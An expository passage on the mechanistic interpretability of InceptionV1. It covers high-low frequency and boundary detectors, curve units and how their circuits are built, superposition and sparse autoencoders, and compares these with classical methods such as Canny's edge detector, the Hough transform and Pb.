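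This is the same arithmetic as the edge filter in the first section, applied to a map of texture frequency instead of brightness. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that the weights also follow a 1-2-1 pattern along each column, as in the Sobel filter, a classical edge filter that gives the middle row twice the weight of the rows above and below.

The clean division into two factors could be partly due to InceptionV1's design, which passes the signals between these layers through a small number of channels. But the researchers found the same two factors in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, including where this bottleneck is absent. They found the detectors about 30% of the way through each network.

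### Why designers had not included them

*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) described such units in AlexNet a few months before *Zoom In*. Entezari and Bair called them blur-contrast boundary units and estimated that 36 of the 256 units in the second layer, or 14%, were primarily of this type. These units are easy to miss. The researchers first tested the network with 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, as neuroscientists had done with monkeys, and only one blur-contrast boundary unit in the second layer met their strict criterion for blur selectivity. Blurring the whole shape increases a unit's response on one side of the boundary and decreases it on the other, so the two effects can cancel. They found most of the 36 by inspecting the photographs that produced the strongest and weakest responses in every unit.

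The main operation was already known. Entezari and Bair connect these units to a long line of research on second-order boundaries, where the texture changes but the average brightness may stay the same. Scattering networks contain a similar operation, since a fine wavelet in the first layer followed by a coarse one in the second responds where fine texture begins or ends. This pairing appears in scattering networks because they combine scales systematically. Their final averaging blurs the boundary's position.

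Designers had not singled out a change from sharp to blurred as a feature for recognising objects. One likely reason is that focus is a property of the camera, so a designer thinking about a bird's shape and surface would not include it. But many ImageNet photographs show a sharp bird in front of a blurred background, so focus helps locate the bird. General methods for comparing textures also detected many of the same changes.

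In 2020 some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that biological brains might contain high-low frequency detectors. Ding and colleagues have since found a partial match in mice. Many of the cells they studied have a two-part receptive field, in which one part responds to a fixed pattern and the other to almost any portion of a particular texture. In about 77% of cells, the texture part favoured higher frequencies. The researchers also tested model cells on images in which striped patterns replaced birds and their backgrounds. For 39% of the cells, the image that drew the strongest response had a boundary defined by frequency alone, compared with 22% for orientation alone. They compare the cells to high-low frequency detectors, but the coarse half of the mouse receptive field requires a specific pattern, whereas the low-frequency mixture in InceptionV1 responds to coarse textures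 in general.

### Boundary detectors

High-low frequency detectors contribute most to the boundary detectors in the next layer, mixed3b. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the strongest overall connections to high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. One of these, unit 345, responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It has positive weights for high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line, whichever side the fine texture is on. It also receives input from detectors of ordinary edges, colour contrasts and line endings. Negative weights let signs of a boundary inhibit a unit where the object it detects should be continuous.

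The best-known classical counterpart is the Pb detector (for "probability of boundary"), which David Martin, Charless Fowlkes and Jitendra Malik published in 2004. It places a small disc on the image, cuts it in half along a possible boundary and compares the two halves in brightness, colour and texture. For each of these cues it makes a histogram of each half, *g* and *h*, and computes

χ² = ½ Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / (*g*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ)

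Suppose the texture on one side is 80% fine and 20% smooth, and on the other 10% fine and 90% smooth. The difference between the two sides is ½(0.49/0.9 + 0.49/1.1) = 0.49, and it would be 0 if they were identical. A logistic regression trained on hand-drawn outlines combines the cues into the probability of a boundary.

Both systems pass a weighted sum of several cues through a nonlinear function, but they construct the texture cue differently. Swapping the histograms *g* and *h* leaves χ² unchanged, so Pb discards the direction of the texture change immediately. InceptionV1 first builds separate detectors for the two directions and combines them a layer later, as it does with opposite Gabor filters. Pb's histograms can also detect many kinds of texture difference, while high-low frequency detectors respond only to differences in frequency.

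Pb and InceptionV1 also differ in their training data, since Pb learned from boundaries that people outlined and InceptionV1 learned only from object labels. InceptionV1's boundary detectors are therefore stronger evidence that boundaries help recognition, but they may not locate boundaries accurately. Scoring mixed3b units against the same human outlines would measure their accuracy.

### Limits of the inventory

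The families are human categories, and Olah's group described many of them as categories of convenience, though they suspected that some reflect real divisions among the features. The researchers studied a few families in great detail but spent only a few minutes on other units. Many units in mixed3b did not fit any family. Some, for example, seemed to be a step toward detecting an animal's body parts but still responded to many other things.

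Automatic labels also have problems. One earlier method labels each unit with the concept in a labelled image set that best matches its responses. It labelled one mixed3b unit "cat", but closer inspection suggested that the unit detects whiskers pointing left.

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are a more basic problem. The standard example is unit 55 in mixed4e, a later layer, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualizations show all three rather than a shape they share. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher can't interpret separately.

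Olah and colleagues attribute such units to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, four units can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. A unit in the next layer adds the responses of one pair, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 for its own feature and 0 for each of the others, because any other pair shares at most one unit with its own. Each of the four units responds to three unrelated features. The scheme fails when features occur together. If one feature activates the first two units and another activates the last two, all six detectors output 1. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear in the same place, such as dogs and cars.

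A list of units is not a complete list of features if some features are spread over several units. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers of InceptionV1, which express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionaries were two to eight times as large as the layer. Gorton found interpretable features that were not apparent in any single unit, and separated some polysemantic units into simpler parts.

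### Early features in vision transformers

Vision transformers are even more prone to polysemantic units, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders from the start. For a vector *x* that represents one image patch at some layer, the autoencoder computes

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)), *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Each entry of *z* is a feature. The researchers annotated about 6,600 of these features by hand, 200 per layer in three models: a transformer trained on class labels, CLIP and DINOv2. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features in every layer easier to interpret than single units.

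The features progress from colours and lines to parts of objects, much as they do in convolutional networks. The second layer of the transformer trained on labels has curve detectors that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. The early layers also contain position detectors, which respond to particular rows, columns or patches regardless of what the image shows. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so it has no such features by design. The classical recogniser of 2010 recorded position more crudely by encoding strips and quarters of the image separately.

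The architecture also affects one corner detector in the first layer, which responds to an L-shaped corner that is well aligned with the grid of patches, but not to the same corner when it is split between patches. A convolutional corner detector avoids this problem because it slides across the image in small steps. SIFT also uses a fixed grid, but it avoids abrupt changes by sharing gradients between neighbouring cells.

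## Curve detectors compared with classical edge and curve detection

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at a different orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls them probably the best characterised units in the network. In classical computer vision, the standard methods for finding curves usually run an edge detector to mark the edge pixels, then a second program to work out which of them belong to the same curve.

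### Canny's edge detector

Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, began with three requirements. An edge detector should find real edges without marking noise, place each edge accurately, and mark each edge only once. Canny then looked for the filter *f* that best meets these requirements on a one-dimensional step in brightness of height *A*, with random noise of strength *n*₀. The first two requirements become quantities to maximise:

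detection = (*A*/*n*₀) · |∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*| / √(∫ *f*(*x*)² d*x*)

localisation = (*A*/*n*₀) · |*f*′(0)| / √(∫ *f*′(*x*)² d*x*)

The integral in the numerator of the first formula covers only the half of the filter on the bright side of the step. Detection compares the response at the edge with the filter's typical response to noise. Localisation is high when the response has a sharp peak, which noise can't move far.

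Maximising the product of these two quantities gives a filter that subtracts one flat box from another. On a noisy edge, the filter's output has many small peaks close together, so the detector would mark the same edge several times. The third requirement prevents this by setting a minimum average distance between noise peaks.

Making a filter four times wider doubles its detection score but halves its localisation score, so no single width is best for both. The best shape Canny found numerically is close to the first derivative of a Gaussian. He used the derivative itself because it is much faster to compute in two dimensions, although the product of the two scores is about 20% lower. Canny chose the criteria for this hand-engineered filter, but numerical optimisation largely determined its shape.

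On an image, the detector works in four steps:

1. Smoothing: the program blurs the image with a Gaussian to reduce noise.
2. Gradient: it computes the strength and direction of the change in brightness at each pixel.
3. Non-maximum suppression: it keeps a pixel only if the gradient there is stronger than at the neighbours on either side, measured across the edge.
4. Hysteresis: it keeps every remaining pixel above a high threshold, along with any pixels above a low threshold that connect to one of these.

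The first three steps turn a blurry edge into a thin line. Here is one row of pixels across an edge, with smoothing weights of ¼, ½ and ¼:

```
pixels             10   10   10   50   90   90   90
after smoothing    10   10   20   50   80   90   90
right minus left        10   40   60   40   10
```

Five pixels have a positive gradient, but only the middle one, with 60, is a maximum. Non-maximum suppression removes the other four.

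The last step deals with edges whose strength varies along their length. Suppose the pixels along one edge have strengths of 70, 64, 45, 38, 52, 41 and 66. A single threshold of 50 would break this edge in two places, a problem Canny calls streaking. With thresholds of 60 and 30, the three strongest pixels pass the high threshold, and the detector keeps the other four because they pass the low one and are connected to those three. It discards a separate chain with strengths of 35, 48 and 40 because no pixel in it reaches 60, even though the middle pixel is stronger than three of those kept on the first edge. Canny recommends a high threshold two or three times the low one.

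A classical edge detector outputs a set of edge pixels, each with a strength and a direction. The output shows where brightness changes, but not whether the pixels form a circle, a straight line or the outline of a cat.

### Voting for a circle

The Hough transform finds lines or curves that have a simple equation. Paul Hough patented the original method in 1962. Duda and Hart (1972), in *Use of the Hough Transformation To Detect Lines and Curves in Pictures*, improved the method for straight lines and extended it to circles.

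To find circles with a radius of 5 pixels, the program creates a counter for every possible centre (*a*, *b*). Each edge point (*x*, *y*) then adds one vote to every centre that satisfies

(*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² = 25

On a grid of whole numbers, each point votes for 12 centres. Edge points at (15, 10), (10, 15) and (7, 6) give these totals:

| Centre | Edge points that vote for it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
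| (10, 10) | All three | 3 |
| (15, 15) | (15, 10) and (10, 15) | 2 |
| (12, 6) | (15, 10) and (7, 6) | 2 |
| (7, 11) | (10, 15) and (7, 6) | 2 |
| 27 other centres | One each | 1 |

The program reports a circle centred on (10, 10). A stray edge point at (2, 4) would add 12 votes elsewhere without changing the result. The three points on the circle are far apart, so the method also works when something hides most of the circle.

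If a circle's radius is unknown, it becomes a third dimension of the array of counters. With 100 possible values for each parameter, a line needs 10,000 counters, a circle needs a million, and an ellipse, which has five parameters, needs ten billion. Duda and Hart therefore considered it important that the curve have few parameters, although the method extends in principle to any curve with an equation.

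Their own test, on a picture of a box, shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 35 votes, the program found nine lines, all real, but missed two edges on top of the box. One contained very few points, and the other fell between two of the nine angles the program tried. With a threshold of 24, the program would have found the first edge but also a false line. False lines can arise because the method counts points along a line without checking whether they are next to one another.

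### Linking edges into chains

Most outlines in photographs can't be described by a simple equation, so a third group of methods links edge points into ordered chains. *A Multi-stage Approach to Curve Extraction* (Guo, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes these chains from edge maps such as Canny's and from boundary-probability maps such as Pb's.

Their program starts with a very low edge threshold, which keeps nearly all the real edges along with many false ones. Next it looks for small groups of about five edges that could lie on one smooth curve. Where an edge has only one plausible neighbour at each end, the program links them immediately. Where there are several, it compares the possible paths by their average cost per edge. Each link in a path costs

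0.2 · (gap between the two edges) + 0.8 · (difference in their directions)

Linking a path to an edge 2 pixels away that turns by 0.1 radians adds a penalty of 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48. Linking it to an edge 1 pixel away that turns by 0.8 radians adds 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84. The program selects the link with the lower penalty, which is the smoother continuation even though it is farther away.

A learned step then merges chains that meet end to end, using cues such as colour, texture and curvature, and another removes chains that are unlikely to be real contours. Guo and colleagues work in stages because an overall score applied directly to the edges can be misleading. A long path through a few very strong edges may score well even though most of it crosses areas without edges. Their method bridges gaps of only a couple of pixels and leaves larger ones to later processing.

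### Edges in natural images

All three kinds of method depend on the edge detector, and natural images violate many of its assumptions. Canny's derivation assumes that an edge looks the same along its length, at least locally, which is false at corners. *On Detection of Faint Edges in Noisy Images* (2017) adds that smoothing can weaken an edge or blend it with a nearby edge, and that shading can make the boundary between two objects very faint. People can often still see such a boundary because it continues consistently over a long distance.

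Searching for consistency over long distances takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible curves. Ofir, Galun and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Detection of Curved Edges at Low SNR*, describe most edge detectors as fast but reliable only on fairly clean images. Their method searches an enormous set of curves in time nearly proportional to the number of pixels.

Texture produces too many edges rather than too few. Each hair in a patch of fur can cause a real change in brightness, and a linking program can join these changes into chains that look like contours. Guo and colleagues observed that real contours usually have few other edges beside them, and used this as one of their cues. Canny proposed treating texture as noise, but found this straightforward only for textures that resemble filtered random noise.

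### Unit 379 on photographs

Nick Cammarata and other members of Olah's group studied the ten curve units of mixed3b in 2020. According to Olah and colleagues, the units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Most of the work with photographs was on one of them, unit 379.

Unit 379 is active at about 11% of positions in ImageNet photographs. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually well below zero and produces no output. Strong responses are rare, and their frequency falls roughly exponentially with their size.

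The researchers sampled photographs from across the unit's full range of responses, including the negative values that the ReLU sets to zero. The strongest responses came from clear curves at the expected orientation. Weak positive responses came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Responses near zero mostly came from straight lines or images with no arcs, and the most negative responses came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's best orientation.

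Many of the photographs that produced the strongest responses in unit 379 showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks. To check, the researchers multiplied each response in the previous layer by its weight into the unit. They then synthesised an image of the features whose products were largest in magnitude, positive or negative. This procedure, called attribution, showed that the curves were responsible for the strong responses.

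Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit responded. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, meaning curves more than 45 degrees off. Nearly all the images that activated the unit strongly were labelled as curves, but many that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata had noticed.

Because weak responses are far more common than strong ones, the researchers also measured how much each category contributes to the unit's expected activation. A response's contribution is its size multiplied by how often it occurs. If a unit outputs 10 at 10% of positions and 500 at 0.5%, the weak responses contribute 1 and the strong ones 2.5, so the strong ones make up 71% of the total despite being twenty times rarer. For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves together contribute 55% of the expected activation.

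The other 45% comes from images labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. The researchers put this down to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Attribution revealed faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated, and Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images. But attribution is not a fully independent check, because its pictures consist of features that feed into unit 379. Many of these features respond to lines and curves themselves, so the pictures may show a clear curve where the photograph contains only a hint of one. A second person labelling the same images would help separate labelling errors from real responses to other things.

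### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To see how the ten units cover different orientations, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of them and recorded the responses of all ten. Each unit's response peaked at one orientation and fell smoothly on either side. As one unit's response fell, a neighbouring unit's response rose.

Photographs don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers also drew simple curves with known orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on ImageNet. A value that high would practically never occur in a normal distribution, but the unit's responses have a much longer tail. If they are zero at 89% of positions and follow an exponential distribution at the rest, about two positions in a million would reach this level. These drawings are therefore extreme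 inputs for the unit, but photographs can probably produce equally strong responses.

The drawings showed that each unit responds to a wide range of radii, and to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter, because a tight arc turns through more directions than a shallow one of the same length. A complete circle contains every orientation of curve. A straight edge contains no curve, but it still produces a partial response within a narrow range of angles, as if it were a curve with a very large radius.

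Changing the drawings' colours or filling in the shapes had little effect on the units' responses. The synthetic images that activate the units most strongly, however, have contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve. The two findings are compatible if a change of colour across the curve strengthens the response but the particular colours hardly matter.

Angles were a harder test, because a unit that just adds up line segments at suitable orientations would respond to them too. Each unit responded when either side of an angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the strongest response increased at every step. The units are therefore selective for curves, but only partly, since they also respond to angles.

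### Four claims about the curve units

The researchers divided the statement "these units detect curves" into four separate claims:

- Causality: the curve itself activates the unit, not something that often accompanies curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to many kinds of curve, regardless of radius, colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no important second function.
- Family: together, the units cover all orientations.

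The evidence that curves cause these units to respond is strong. Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for making varied images. Geirhos and colleagues' rigged networks show that feature visualization would not be enough by itself, but the evidence from drawings doesn't depend on it. Each drawing contains little besides a curve, and changing only the curve's orientation turns the response on or off. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) provide further support in *Curve Circuits*. They set a network's weights by hand to detect curves and obtained responses similar to those of the learned units.

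The curve detectors generalize across the properties that the researchers varied, but these were varied mainly in simple drawings. The photographs cover a wider range of textures and lighting, but the researchers had less control over the curves in them.

Purity is the hardest claim to establish because it concerns everything that does not activate the unit. Olah and colleagues accept that a unit might also respond to another kind of stimulus that is rare or produces weaker responses. The detailed labelling covered only one of the ten units, and 45% of that unit's expected activation came from images without a recognised curve. However, the mixed3b units are cleaner than the curve units in earlier layers, which also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.

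Whether a unit is pure can also depend on how one describes it. In the next layer, mixed4a, unit 406 looks like an impure detector of upward curves, since it also responds at two unrelated angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so it can also be described as having a single function, detecting tilted circles.

The family claim is only roughly true of the ten units, because measurements with drawn curves show two large gaps and some smaller ones in their coverage of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) also describes the coverage as coarse. Other units in mixed3b respond to curves at two different orientations and fill some of the gaps, and Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in that layer. The layer as a whole therefore covers orientation better than the ten units do. The same kind of measurement works on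 other architectures. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* maps the orientations covered by a transformer's curve features by drawing a curve in every image patch.

### A graded response instead of an equation

Classical methods and curve units both combine local evidence of edges over a larger region, but they produce different kinds of output.

| Method | Output | Information about the curve's shape | Links separate pieces |
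|---|---|---|---|
| Canny's detector | Edge pixels | Local direction only | Only to decide which weak pixels to keep |
| Hough transform | Parameters, such as a centre and radius | Complete, for shapes with an equation | No, it counts votes |
| Guo and colleagues' program | Ordered chains of edge points | The path itself | Yes |
| Curve unit | One number at each position | Approximate orientation | No |

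A strong response from unit 379 at a given position means there is probably a curve of roughly the right orientation nearby. It doesn't give the radius, and a moderate response could come from a good curve at a slightly wrong angle or from a poor one at the right angle. The position is also approximate. For a 224×224 image, mixed3b has a grid of 28×28 positions, one every 8 pixels in each direction, while Canny's detector works at the level of single pixels.

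The graded response suits InceptionV1 because the network classifies objects, and later units that detect circles or spirals can combine approximate evidence from several curve units. A unit's tolerance of different radii would be a disadvantage in a program that measures the diameter of a pipe, because that program needs the actual radius.

Canny's detector has a separate thresholding and linking stage, which can discard a faint stretch of edge before later processing unless a strong pixel connects to it. A curve unit has no such stage and adds faint evidence directly to strong evidence, although the ReLUs in earlier layers also act as thresholds and may remove some of the faint evidence.

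### Sensitivity to small changes

Responses to drawn curves did not vary smoothly. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same problem in other families of units, including the complex Gabor units of conv2d1. They had varied only these two properties, and expected that changing the pixels freely would reveal worse failures.

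The output of Canny's detector can also change abruptly. If only one pixel in an edge has a gradient magnitude above the high threshold of 60, and that magnitude falls from 61 to 59, the whole edge disappears. But this happens only near a threshold and is predictable from the gradient. Fixed, simple filters compute the gradient, so a small change in the pixels changes it only slightly. The learned units' large jumps have no equally simple explanation.

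### Broken contours

Two neighbouring parts of a long curve can activate curve units at different positions, but nothing in mixed3b marks the two responses as belonging to the same curve. Guo and colleagues' program records such links explicitly. A network might still link the parts implicitly in later layers, where units have larger receptive fields.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, show that convolutional networks can learn to combine separate edge elements into one continuous contour, which is called contour integration. After further training on contour detection, networks pretrained on ImageNet did this much as people do, without connections within a layer or feedback from later layers. They needed receptive fields that grew gradually from layer to layer, and the further training had to concentrate on gentle curves.

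Ordinary training on photographs often doesn't produce this ability. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into short pieces and asked 50 people and over 1,000 networks to choose the object from 12 categories. Guessing would give 8.3%. Most networks did well on complete outlines, so the breaks caused the difficulty. For images with the most pieces, the researchers' fitted curves give an accuracy of about 83% for people and 15% for pretrained networks used without adjustment. Training a new linear classifier on broken outlines raised the networks' accuracy to about 44%.

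Networks trained on more images did much better, and the amount of data mattered more than architecture. GPT-4o came close to the human results. Both people and networks did better with short line segments than with dots in the same places, so the networks were using the direction of the segments to some extent. The experiment tested whole networks, not curve units, so it can't show which step failed. The curve units might respond too weakly to broken outlines, or later layers might fail to combine their responses.

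### Combing

Curve units respond more strongly when short lines cross or touch the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this effect combing. It is easiest to see in feature visualizations, where small lines point inwards and outwards along the curve.

None of the classical methods has this property. Canny's detector would mark the short lines as additional edges. In the Hough transform, the lines would add votes mostly for other circles, since most of their points lie off the curve. Guo and colleagues' program counts extra edges beside a chain as evidence against that chain.

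Combing also occurs in other networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. There is weak evidence for it in monkeys. When other researchers synthesised images to activate a cell in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the images that activated the cell most strongly showed a circular shape with lines sticking out.

The researchers offer several possible explanations for combing but do not favour any of them. Many curves in photographs have lines at right angles to them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing could also help the network use curve units to detect fur, or the short lines could increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. It could also be a side effect of how the network suppresses responses to repeated parallel lines, with no use of its own. Combing also occurs in line detectors, so an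 explanation based only on wheels and clocks would be incomplete.

### Tracing curves with the units

The researchers built prototypes to test whether the curve units could do the job of a classical program. The first used attribution to highlight the parts of an image that activated the units. Lines and curves stood out clearly, but small perpendicular lines appeared along them because of combing. The researchers were unsure how much these perpendicular lines would matter in practice, and thought editing the units' weights might remove them.

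A second prototype produced equations by adjusting the parameters of splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. It used the same kind of optimisation as feature visualization, which adjusts pixels instead. The prototype turns the units' graded responses into curves that another program can measure or draw, which the units don't do on their own.

The researchers did not compare either prototype in detail with the best classical programs, and thought that classical algorithms tuned for tracing curves would probably do better. They considered it more promising to combine the curve units with others in the same network. They used non-negative matrix factorisation on several photographs of butterflies to find a group of units that respond to butterflies, then fitted splines to the curves in the parts of the image where these units responded. The program could then trace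 a butterfly's outline in a new photograph, whereas an edge detector alone would also mark the leaves behind it.

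## How the network builds curve detectors and encodes orientation

Drawings and photographs show what the curve units of mixed3b respond to, but not how the network computes those responses. Finding that out is the construction test from the first section, and it requires following the weights through five convolutional layers, from the pixels to mixed3b.

### From Gabor filters to curve units

Rohin Shah outlines the sequence in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research. Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, or "proto-lines". These feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn feed the curve units. By layer, the main parts are:

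| Layer | Parts of the curve circuit |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabor units and rough lines |
| conv2d2 | Lines, concentric curves, combed edges |
| mixed3a | Early curves |
| mixed3b | Ten curve units |

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe concentric-curve units, which respond best to several small curves nested inside one another. The researchers believe these units help later ones tolerate different radii. Combed-edge units respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, and they contribute to the combing effect in mixed3b.

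The curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. The researchers call these responses echoes, and the mixed3b units do not have them.

### Weights along the tangent

The connection from one early curve unit to one curve unit in mixed3b is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The network does not store this grid directly, because the signal first passes through a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. Researchers therefore multiply the two steps together:

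*W*(*p*) = Σₖ *v*ₖ(*p*) *u*ₖ

Here *u*ₖ is the weight from the early unit to intermediate channel *k*, and *v*ₖ(*p*) is the weight from that channel, at position *p*, to the curve unit.

Olah and colleagues found that when the two units have the same orientation, the large positive weights in this grid form the shape of the curve itself. At each point along its preferred curve, the later unit adds up evidence for a small curve tangent to it. Early units with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. If an early unit's orientation is slightly different, its positive weights are larger on the side of the curve that it matches better.

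One early orientation can serve for nearly the whole arc because the curve turns little within the grid. Positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart, so the centres of a 5×5 grid span 32 pixels. A circle with a radius of 60 pixels turns only about 31 degrees over that distance, or about 15 degrees on either side of the middle.

To see what the negative weights do, suppose a simplified unit detects an arch, like the top of a circle, from line detectors at three positions. It gives a weight of +1 to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the centre and a falling line on the right. It gives −1 to a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right.

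| Image | Left | Centre | Right | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Flat line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl (the arch turned by 180°) | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Without its negative weights, the unit would output 1 for the bowl, because an arch and a bowl both run flat through the centre. This shared flat section is a likely source of the echoes in the earlier layers, and the negative weights from opposing curves would explain why mixed3b has no echoes. The simplified unit also responds partially to a straight line, as the real curve detectors do.

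A curve unit must also distinguish one strong line from a texture of parallel stripes. It seems to do this with weak negative weights for lines alongside the curve. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that combing may be an easy way to get a similar effect, since edge detectors in conv2d1 already have negative weights for perpendicular lines in conv2d0.

Multiplying weights across layers can mislead because it skips the ReLU in between. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of boundary unit 345, which has positive weights for high-low frequency detectors facing either way. Suppose fine texture at some point contributes +1 to one of these detectors and −1 to its opposite. The multiplied weights add to 0, as if fine texture had no effect on the boundary unit. With the ReLUs in place, the sum is max(0, 1) + max(0, −1) = 1. For the curve units, the responses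 to drawn curves provide a check, since they are computed with every ReLU in place.

### Rotated copies of one circuit

One explanation covers all ten curve units, because their weights are roughly rotated copies of one another. Turning the simplified arch detector clockwise by 90 degrees gives a detector for a curve shaped like a closing bracket. Its three positions now run from top to bottom, and its flat line has become a vertical one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this symmetry as

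*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*))

where *T* replaces each unit with its counterpart at another orientation. The grid of weights turns by the same angle. Ten early and ten late units, evenly spaced, would have 100 grids between them, but only ten different angles between an early unit and a late one. Ten grids would therefore determine the rest.

The units' responses have a matching symmetry, called equivariance. If *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten responses to an image *x*, and *g* is a rotation by 36 degrees, then

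*f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*)

On the left, *g* rotates the image, and on the right, it moves each response to the next unit in the family. This holds only approximately for the curve units because their orientations are unevenly spaced and leave gaps. To illustrate the circuit, the researchers chose four units 90 degrees apart with especially clean weights, so the published diagrams show the symmetry at its best.

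Designers of classical features use a formula to make rotated copies of a filter. A Gabor bank repeats one filter at several angles, and the directional filters in the network version of HOG are all combinations of the same two filters. InceptionV1 had to learn each rotated copy separately. Similarly, a fully connected network trained on images learns the same Gabor-like filter separately at different positions, while convolution builds in those copies.

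Olah and colleagues tried building in rotation as well, by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. They did not tune the network, and its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned detectors for curves, boundaries and oriented fur, families that also form without this constraint.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for such families. It proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant. The proof requires the whole function to be exactly symmetric and to largely determine the weights, which mathematicians have established for many networks but not all. The symmetry requirement fits mirror images better than rotations, since a mirrored photograph of a dog still looks ordinary,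 while an upside-down dog is unusual. Mirrored pairs of units are common in InceptionV1's middle layers. The rotated curve units probably have more to do with small pieces of outline occurring at every angle, even in upright photographs.

Researchers found most of these families by eye. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search in mixed3b. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that receives the activity for one image and learns to predict the activity for 32 versions of it (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection). This shows how each feature changes as the image turns. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, as expected for a line. Grouping the features by symmetry reproduced many of the families people had identified.

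### A curve detector written by hand

Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to write its weights without training a network. The researchers did this in *Curve Circuits*. According to Shah, one of them set the weights without looking at those of the original network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers.

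The hand-written network has around 50,000 parameters. Shah estimates that symmetry reduces the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50, leaving the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters. Most of the remaining work consists of giving each unit, at each stage, positive weights for simpler shapes that lie along its own tangent.

In tests on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written curve units responded much like the natural ones. This is strong evidence that combining lines and small curves along a tangent is enough to produce the main behaviour of a curve unit. A network built from an explanation that got an important step wrong would probably have failed.

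The hand-written units were less robust to colour and texture than the natural ones. The explanation therefore omits something in the natural circuit, possibly its response to colour contrast. In InceptionV1, line detectors have positive weights for a change of colour across the line and negative weights for a change along it. Many small weights also remain unexplained. Researchers usually study the largest weights first, and *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much the rest contribute to the computation.

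Drawn curves are also an easy test, and agreement on them provides less evidence about the weak responses that make up much of unit 379's activity on ImageNet. A harder test is to replace the natural units with the hand-written ones. Any loss of accuracy would measure how much the explanation leaves out.

The hand-written network is also a hand-engineered feature detector in the classical sense, since a person chose every weight. But its design came from studying a trained network, while Canny started from requirements he set in advance.

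### Curve features spread over several units

The circuit explains ten units, but the layer's curve features may not correspond to single units. Gorton's sparse autoencoder for this layer covered only the part that contains the curve units. Some of its features closely matched known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations between those of the known units. The network already represented these intermediate orientations as combinations of units.

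Gorton also examined unit 359, a "double curve" unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder expressed most of the unit's activity with three features. Two responded to one orientation each, and the third still responded to both. To test whether the third was a failure of the method, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The feature that responded to both orientations became weaker, and the other two became stronger. This suggests that unit 359 carries two separate features in superposition. However, the researcher chooses the penalty, so the experiment shows which description is sparser but not which one later layers use.

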